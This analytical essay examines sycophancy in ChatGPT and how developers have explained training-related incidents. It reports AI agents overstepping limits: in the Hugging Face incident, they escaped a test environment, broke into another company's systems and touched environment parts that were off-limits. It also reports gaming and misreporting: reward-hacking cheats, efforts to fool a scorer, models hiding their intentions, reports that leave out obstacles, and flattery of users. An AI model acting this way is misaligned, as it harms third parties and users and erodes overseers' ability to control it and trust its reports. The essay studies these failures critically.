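*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then gave several models personal dilemmas from Reddit and compared their advice with and without each student's history. Adding a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, called a memory profile, increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but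 the full conversations made that model 25% more agreeable. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to one user and designed to draw inappropriate agreement, and varied the context given to the model before each message.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
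|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long exchange about science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The long technical exchange alone | −1.45 |

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given the user's own profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the models were not simply reacting to the presence of a profile.

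ChatGPT's memory would probably have a smaller effect than the measured 6.97 points. The profile was complete and accurate, and it came directly before a message written for that person, whereas real memories are often patchy or irrelevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this part of their work as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday behavior. They also may not have tested the April 25 version of GPT-4o.

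Unlike a thumbs reward, memory affects each answer as the model writes it, so the same weights can produce more flattery for a long-standing user than for someone with an empty account. Offline tests that send a model isolated prompts would underestimate this problem, a criticism Jain and colleagues make of sycophancy tests in general. But memory alone can't easily explain why HH was worse than GG, since many users had saved memories before the update. HH would have had to save more about them or respond more strongly to what it had saved.

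The thumbs reward could have produced that stronger response. The simulated experiment showed that a model can learn from approval which users to flatter, and saved memories would give ChatGPT similar clues about its users. If OpenAI's training conversations included memories, the model could have learned from the reward to use them to please people. Nobody has published a test of the thumbs reward combined with memories, which is one of the interactions that OpenAI's account would require.

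### The ablation that would settle the cause

Together, the experiments show that people often reward flattery, especially on personal matters, and that training on approval can produce it, but not that the thumbs reward was the main cause in April 2025. GPT-4o could also have picked up flattery from its earlier training, from side-by-side comparisons, from graders that scored supportive answers highly, or from memory. These would all produce similar answers, so outsiders can't identify the cause from the flattery alone.

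OpenAI could settle the question by retraining HH without the thumbs reward and GG with it, keeping the data and everything else the same.

The company would also have to decide how to weight the primary signal. The table shows how often the model in the earlier business-plan example flatters the user under each combination of weights. With the thumbs signal removed from the worst mixture, the model still flatters the user 14% of the time, because the primary signal has less than its full weight.

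| | No thumbs reward | Thumbs reward at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal at 1 | 5% | 27% |
| Primary signal at 0.6 | 14% | 55% |

The thumbs reward therefore adds 22 percentage points when the primary signal has its full weight and 41 when that signal is weakened. A single ablation would give only one of these figures, so OpenAI would need to compare all four versions to separate the flattery caused by the new reward from that caused by weakening the old one.

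The experiment should also test every version with and without saved memories, and include personal questions in which the user is clearly wrong. If one version flattered users in 20% of conversations and another in 25%, about 1,100 test prompts for each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Repeating each training run at least once would show how much the results vary by chance.

Training the extra versions would take more computing power than testing them, but probably not a prohibitive amount. Meta needed 256 high-end chips for one or two days to train each round of its 70-billion-parameter model with the heart reward. OpenAI's runs may have been much larger, but it could have started with a smaller model and repeated only the most informative comparisons at full size.

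## What changed in OpenAI's models and documents after the rollback

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to change how it tests, approves and announces ChatGPT updates. Outsiders can check some of these promises against the models and documents the company has released since, but others concern internal decisions that leave little public evidence.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What only OpenAI can see |
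|---|---|---|
| Treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good | Launches that OpenAI plans in public and then cancels | Versions it rejects quietly, and how bad a result has to be |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Scores that it chooses to publish | Whether it tests every update, and what score would fail |
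| Give hands-on testers more weight | Almost nothing | What the testers reported and who overruled them |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test "in some cases" | Invitations to users, and what those users report | How it picks the cases and uses the responses |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | New tests that it describes in system cards | Which measures decide between versions, including daily return |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes and any test results published with them | Most of the changes that it does not announce |

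The commitment to alpha testing was the weakest, because OpenAI promised it only "in some cases" and could meet that promise with a single launch. The testing could still be useful, because volunteers can explain what bothers them about a model. But people who sign up to try a new ChatGPT early may like it more than most users do.

### A sycophancy score as a reward

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as OpenAI's default model on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a section on how OpenAI trained the model against sycophancy. OpenAI had the model respond in conversations representative of those on ChatGPT, scored the responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI added that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than changing post-training, which is close to what Parakhin had argued during the rollback.

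In the earlier business-plan example, the sycophancy score would be a third term in the sum of rewards. With weights of 0.6 for the primary signal and 0.4 for the thumbs signal, the model was candid 45% of the time. That rises to 94% if the new score subtracts 0.3 from the flattering answer's total reward, or to 69% if the grader only partly detects the flattery and subtracts 0.1. OpenAI could therefore have made GPT-5 much less flattering while keeping the thumbs reward, which it did not mention in the section on sycophancy.

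OpenAI reported these results for GPT-5's fast model, which answered most questions, and for its slower reasoning model.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in early A/B tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 0.040 | Not reported |

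The fast model's offline score was 64% below GPT-4o's, which roughly agreed with the live measurement. OpenAI had admitted in May that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, and the live figures show that it was fixing this problem.

OpenAI did not explain the scale, so 0.052 could be either an average rating or the share of answers that a grader called sycophantic. It also gave no absolute figure for live conversations. A fall of 75% could mean a drop from 20% of answers to 5%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

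OpenAI made the comparison with the latest GPT-4o and gave no score for HH or GG. By August it had a working measure of sycophancy that it could have used to show how much worse HH was and whether GG was "more balanced". Georgetown Law had asked for such a comparison a month earlier.

OpenAI also seems to have used much the same measure to train GPT-5 and to test it. Both times it scored answers to conversations resembling real ones, and it did not say whether the graders differed. A model can learn to exploit whatever its grader misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o gives 100 sycophantic answers, of which the grader catches 80 gushing ones and misses 20 subtler ones. If GPT-5 is trained with that grader and gives 20 gushing answers and 40 subtler ones, OpenAI would measure a fall of 75%, although the real fall is 40%. The live measurement has the same weakness if it used the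 same grader.

OpenAI also disclosed in the card that it still used users' preferences to train GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer a message. It trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. This is less risky than training a model on preferences, because a router can only choose among existing models. On OpenAI's own scores, sending every message to the fast model instead of the reasoning model would raise sycophancy by only 0.012.

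### Tests for attachment and delusion

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again, this time to help it recognise and support people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the new version with that of 15 August on two new tests. The first covered unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, and the second covered users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on the first test and from 27.3% to 92.6% on the second.

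These tests cover the most serious failures of April 2025, such as congratulating someone who believes radio signals are coming through the walls, but not praise for a bad business plan. The addendum includes no new sycophancy score.

In August, about a week after the GPT-5 card reported that sycophancy had fallen by roughly 70%, OpenAI's default model was breaking company policy in nearly three-quarters of the test's mental-health cases. OpenAI had deliberately built the test from conversations that its models handled badly, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Even so, a model can flatter much less on average and still fail in the conversations where flattery is most dangerous.

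### What independent tests found

The most detailed outside check on GPT-5 is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit led by Princeton University researchers and published in April. Researchers usually test models through the API, the interface that software developers use. For this audit, research assistants also pasted messages by hand into ChatGPT, because most people use the model there.

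The researchers used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudo-science. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. They tested each opening message on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both ChatGPT and the API, which made 56 conversations. Two assistants and a grading model marked each answer for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

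Harmful behaviour per turn in ChatGPT, weighted for strength, fell by two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That is close to OpenAI's figure for sycophancy, although the audit covered more kinds of behaviour in much harder conversations. The result is good evidence that the improvement was not just a product of OpenAI's grader.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. A strong instance seems to count as more than one in that average, and graders could mark several instances in the same answer, so the average does not mean that nearly every answer was flattering. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours.

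GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed less through the API than in ChatGPT. Someone who tested only through the API would therefore have overestimated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results for GPT-5, from early October 2025, with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October that ratio had roughly reversed. They treat this as a warning that a company can transform a model without changing its name, so any audit quickly goes out of date.

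OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain the reversal, since the company measured a similarly large improvement between its August and October versions. If so, two separate sets of tests show that GPT-5 handled delusional users badly when it was new and much better two months later. It would also mean that OpenAI disclosed the change, though it published its test results only after the auditors had run their October tests.

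The audit was small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The assistants also used temporary chats, so the results leave out any effect of saved memories.

Outside tests also suggest that newer models have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises two that the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But both studies mainly concern vulnerable users, and they used different tests, so they can't show how everyday flattery has changed from one model to the next.

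### Sycophancy in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 system cards include more tests of how its models treat people, but they no longer report a sycophancy score in the sections where readers would look for it. The safety evaluations in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) have no section on sycophancy, though they include long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an artificial user presses the model and reacts to its answers.

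The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) have the same omission. It matters more here because the Instant models continue the line of fast chat models that included gpt-5-main. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI then looked at its live experiments, saw no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the offline and live results differed. In April 2025 it had trusted favourable live results over its testers' doubts, but this time it at least checked the live conversations for the specific harm in question.

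OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long alignment chapter, which covers obeying restrictions, deceiving users and coordinating with other AI agents, and a health chapter, which covers emotional reliance. The table of contents shows no heading for sycophancy in either chapter.

By October, OpenAI had added a test called MentalHealthBench, which appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and, later that month, in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It is probably the new benchmark that Digital Trends describes as also covering ordinary conversations about relationships and stress. If so, the test should catch some sycophancy, but a single mental-health score can't show how much.

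OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This fault is closely related to sycophancy, since users would usually prefer to hear that the work they asked for went smoothly.

OpenAI could easily report sycophancy again. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy and about 5 in 10,000 would not. OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.5. It could use the same procedure to estimate, before release, how often a new model flatters people. The procedure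 would miss flattery that builds up over a conversation, because the older model wrote all the earlier answers, but OpenAI's simulated conversations could cover that.

These cards also describe a safer use of user feedback. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors, gave the same prompts to the new model, and had a grader with web access check the answers. OpenAI used the reports only to select test questions and relied on the grader to judge accuracy, whereas a reward based on thumbs ratings relies on users for both.

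OpenAI still mentions what it rewards, but mostly when discussing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. It also wrote that it was "fairly confident" that no significant training pressure had acted directly on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. In the card's general section on training, however, OpenAI did not name any rewards or say what part users' approval now plays.

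### Announcing small updates

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a small update meant to reduce flattery. It changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT and the low-cost Go plan, but not the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. In the release notes, OpenAI announced more concise answers and less "excessively flattering" language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

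OpenAI also published an addendum, which Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reported in detail. The addendum showed that the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test (higher is better) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions | 50.4 | 48.2 |
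| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

OpenAI had promised to explain the known limitations of even subtle updates, and it did so here. Its April 2025 release note had mentioned no drawbacks.

OpenAI's note contained no sample conversations and no comparison of how much the two versions flattered, as the AI news site Mixed pointed out, according to Infobae. Readers can see that the new version is less accurate but not whether it is less sycophantic. They also can't tell whether reducing flattery caused the errors, because OpenAI shortened the answers at the same time, by about 12% on the health questions.

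That October, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style and now wants the model to adapt its tone to each person's preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, discusses sycophancy among the sections that changed but considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The new style guidance could make flattery harder to police, since a model that adapts to what people like may learn that many of them like praise. A published sycophancy score would be more useful now than under the old guidance.

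### Behaviour as a reason to stop a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later.

The decision fits the promise in the postmortem, since OpenAI had listed both deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. But it came after security incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's models had accessed other companies' systems, and those incidents probably influenced it more than the previous year's promise about flattery. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that was merely too eager to please.

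The GPT-6 Luna update is evidence to the contrary. Hallucination was on the same list, yet OpenAI released a version that made more factual errors than its predecessor. This did not break the promise, because OpenAI had promised only to treat such problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and it may have judged these errors tolerable. But it has not published a threshold for factual errors or flattery, so outsiders can't tell what result would require it to block a launch.

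### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users' approval still mattered to OpenAI commercially after the rollback. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o. So many users protested that OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying subscribers, The Decoder reported. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the new default model.

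Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o described an emotional bond with it, though protesters may also have had other reasons, such as a familiar writing style or a dislike of sudden change. A Syracuse University researcher who analysed posts from the campaign found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a live session with Altman that October. He said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing some users harm "that they really didn't want". He also promised to keep it available to paying adults.

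OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions in protest. The company said it did so because use had declined, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT users choosing the model each day. According to the Wall Street Journal, company officials had also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o still was among people who could use it, because it is a share of all ChatGPT users and OpenAI had limited the model to paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The Decoder estimated that hundreds of thousands of people a day could still be using the model.

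OpenAI was therefore willing to overrule users who loved a harmful model, but not until six months after its first attempt, when far fewer of them were using it. It has since given ChatGPT users settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so people who miss GPT-4o's manner can restore some of it.

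## Other accounts of training that followed an incident

In its May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI linked a fault that users could see to a particular training reward. Nearly a year later, and with more evidence, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful style. Such accounts are rare. After other well-known incidents, developers have mostly blamed instructions or server faults, or mentioned rewards only as part of a longer account about security.

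### How goblins got into ChatGPT

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. The system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI also used a reward signal during reinforcement learning to encourage this style. The signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures, which OpenAI had not intended.

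OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

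The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. This suggested that the personality was involved, but it did not show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt asking for playful language could have caused the increase by itself.

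OpenAI therefore audited the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In its simplest form, the comparison for each reward signal is:

uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one

An audit needs to keep the task the same because a request for a fairy tale may lead to both goblins and high scores. Mixing fairy tales with tax questions could make a reward seem to favor goblins when it does not. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

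Goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might rise from 100 to 400 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 2 to 8 without it. Both would be fourfold increases, though goblins would still be rare without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit over from answers with the prompt to answers without it.

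The habit could also spread through reused data. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the well-rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers may be used to train the model after that. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but judged most mentions of frogs to be legitimate.

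Such a habit can be hard to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction in Codex not to mention them.

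Flattery could have survived the 2025 rollback in the same way. After OpenAI withdrew HH, later models could still have learned to flatter from any of its answers that OpenAI had saved as training examples. OpenAI did not mention checking for this in either of its 2025 posts. HH was in general use for only a few days, so its live conversations probably posed little risk. The answers it wrote during training are a bigger worry because there could have been very many of them.

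### How strong the goblin evidence is

The 76.2% figure is less informative than it looks. It is the share of datasets in which the reward scored creature words higher, but it doesn't show how much higher, and OpenAI did not disclose how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16. If the reward were equally likely to score creature words higher or lower in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show higher scores about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI seems to have looked at several rewards and reported the one that stood out. If it had looked at 20 such rewards, the chance of at least one reaching 16 of 21 by luck would have been nearly one in four.

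With so few datasets, the audit alone would be only suggestive. The explanation is convincing because two separate lines of evidence support it. The reward that favoured goblins was the one for the personality that produced most of them.

It is less clear that the reward favoured the word itself. An answer that mentions a "little goblin" is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the general tone. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the goblin with something duller and scoring the answer again. It reported neither this test nor training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. Goblins did become rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality, but two-thirds of them had come from that personality, so retiring it would have made them rarer whatever their cause.

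Even so, this account is much better evidence than the "early assessment" in the postmortem. OpenAI identified the reward and its purpose, explained how it found that the reward was responsible, and gave figures that readers can at least dispute.

OpenAI could have audited the thumbs reward in a similar way. Flattery is harder to find than mentions of goblins because no single word identifies it, but the sycophancy grader that OpenAI used to train GPT-5 could have detected it. If OpenAI still had the answers from HH's training, it could have sorted them with that grader and checked whether the thumbs reward scored the flattering ones higher.

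In both accounts, OpenAI did not disclose the weight of the reward, how it turned an answer into a score, or any of the scores, and it reported no outside check of its conclusions. The November investigation began because users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, but OpenAI explained only the model's references to goblins. Overfamiliarity is much closer to sycophancy than those references are.

### Why OpenAI published the goblin account

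OpenAI gave no reason for publishing on 29 April 2026, but a small embarrassment that week probably prompted it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI had just posted a document about Codex on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The document contained GPT-5.5's system prompt, in which OpenAI twice told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users spotted the instruction, and Altman joked on X that Codex was having "a goblin moment".

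Gizmodo dates the explanation to the same Monday as Altman's joke, but OpenAI dated it to the Wednesday. Either way, it appeared within days of the prompt and about six weeks after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. OpenAI may have been planning to publish it anyway, but the company had known about the creatures since November and explained them publicly only once people were asking about a very odd instruction.

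OpenAI also risked little by being candid in this case. Nobody had sued it over the goblins, and the story made the company look likeable and good at tracing faults. The story is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI would disclose about a reward that had contributed to someone's death.

### What the Hugging Face reports added about training

A far more serious incident followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and described it as a security incident "during model evaluation".

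OpenAI staff later brought up training in a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, noticed that they had mentioned a training run and a "reward signal", and he suspected that this was the key to what had gone wrong. The company's first explanation had left out rewards, as had its first explanation of the April 2025 update.

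OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Most of it concerns security, but one chapter covers how the models came to behave this way. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating in the training that produced the internal research model chiefly responsible. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another was asked to give a social media post a particular time, although the interface had no way to set one. It took control of parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and was also rewarded.

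OpenAI reviewed millions of training and testing records to see how common this was. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in one of those runs agents had increasingly probed the systems around them. In one run, the overall frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing restricted data, became much more common.

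These increases could have occurred because the rewards taught the models to misbehave, or because the models got better at finding loopholes as they became more capable. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the training with a score of zero for every answer obtained by cheating, and checking whether the increases disappear, but it reported no such experiment. It also did not disclose how often cheating had earned a reward, which would be the most useful number in the report.

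The messages had much worse consequences than the goblins, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. In both cases, it believes that a reward meant for one setting changed behaviour in another. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and rewards them when this helps. It believes that the models generalised from this and began to look for collaborators when they did not have the tool.

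On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI, published their own 91-page report. According to beSpacific's repost of the report (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood had spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

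Their most important contribution was a different account of the agents' goal. OpenAI had written that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then put days of effort into making the automated scorer accept their answers as honest. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

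OpenAI also described attempts to fool the scorer, so the two reports disagree mostly about which aim came first. That disagreement affects how a developer should respond. A developer that thinks its models are trying to get the answers will hide the answers better. If the models have instead learned to target whatever determines their score, hiding the answers won't help much, and the developer needs to find out where in training they learned to do this.

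Mowshowitz's main complaint about OpenAI's report is therefore fair. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the report contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" and no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. METR and Redwood had worked out the agents' motives largely by reading what the agents wrote to themselves, but readers of OpenAI's report had to accept the company's summary. Forlini noticed that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and the company did not answer her question about it. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge how much of the agents' persistence came from their instructions and how much from training.

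The independent report is also seriously limited, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, whereas agents had been exchanging messages during training since May. The investigators could therefore check how the agents behaved during the attack, but not OpenAI's claims about the rewards that had shaped them. One reader in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the restrictions surprising, but noted that OpenAI had planned for two days of access and then twice invited the researchers back. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

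In July, METR called for investigations, preferably by independent researchers, into what drives agents to misbehave and how those motives arise from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August report was narrower. It answered much of the first question, but only for a single week, and the only account of how the motives arose was OpenAI's own.

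### Whether graders see a model's reasoning

The transcripts were useful because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but a badly chosen reward could make them stop writing about it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and taught the model to hide its intentions. It recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning itself.

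A developer can follow this advice by showing its automated graders only the model's answers and actions. OpenAI included such a rule in its reinforcement learning guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the rule as saying that graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. In the guidelines, OpenAI also advises developers to review training tasks for flaws and to have graders penalise attempts to exploit them, which would address the rewarded cheating described in the Hugging Face report.

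This is a statement about what developers should do, not a guarantee that no grader at OpenAI sees the reasoning. OpenAI had disclosed in May that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning as well as the answers during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined that evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

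The May disclosure attracted far less attention than the account of the goblins, but it sets a better example in one respect: outsiders reviewed a claim about how a reward had affected a model. They were still assessing OpenAI's analysis, though, and did not have the training data to run their own.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. The company now also requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model is behaving as intended. If OpenAI published these documents, outsiders could learn about rewards before anything went wrong. They would learn little from the rule about graders alone, because it limits what a grader may look at but not what the grader rewards. The rule would have made no difference in April 2025, when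 the worrying scores came from people clicking on finished answers.

### Accounts from Google, xAI and Anthropic

Other developers have also explained themselves after public failures, though none of the three accounts below describes a reward.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote on the company's blog that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not specify whether "tuning" meant training, hidden instructions added to the system, or both. Like OpenAI's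 first post on sycophancy, his account was prompt and apologetic but too vague for readers to learn much from it.

xAI was more specific about Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had given the bot outdated instructions for about 16 hours. The company said it had run ablations on the instructions to find the lines responsible, and it published them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

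OpenAI's accounts of sycophancy and goblins both lack an ablation. xAI ran one, but it was far easier to do because it required no retraining. xAI's conclusion that the problem was independent of the underlying model was too convenient. An instruction to be blunt doesn't make every chatbot praise Hitler, because a model's response to a bad prompt depends on its training, and xAI disclosed nothing about how its model was trained.

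Anthropic published the most technically detailed of the three accounts in September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had got worse. Anthropic found three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, and in its worst hour affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, and OpenAI had made a similar admission in May.

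The account describes no reward because training did not cause the problem. But its precision shows how much easier it is to disclose a server bug than a flawed reward. Engineers can reproduce the bug, fix it and confirm that it is gone, and rivals gain little from reading about it.

### The six accounts compared

The delays in this table start from different events, so they give only a rough idea of each developer's speed.

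| Account | Trigger | Time to publication | Stated cause | Was a reward described? | Figures | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Gemini images, February 2024 | Users shared absurd pictures | 1 day after Google paused the feature | "Tuning", which could mean training or prompts | No | None | None reported |
| OpenAI on sycophancy, May 2025 | Users complained about flattery | 7 days after the full release | Training, with memory a possible contributor | Yes, the thumbs reward, but not the primary signal | None for rewards or tests | None reported |
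| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic messages | 4 days | Prompt | No | Duration of the faulty instructions | None reported |
| Anthropic on Claude, September 2025 | Users complained about worse answers | 43 days after the first bug appeared | Infrastructure | No, as training was not the cause | Shares of requests affected | None reported |
| OpenAI on goblins, April 2026 | Probably the discovery of an odd prompt | Days after the prompt appeared, five months after OpenAI first measured the habit | Training, with the prompt a contributor | Yes, the Nerdy reward | Word frequencies and audit results | None reported |
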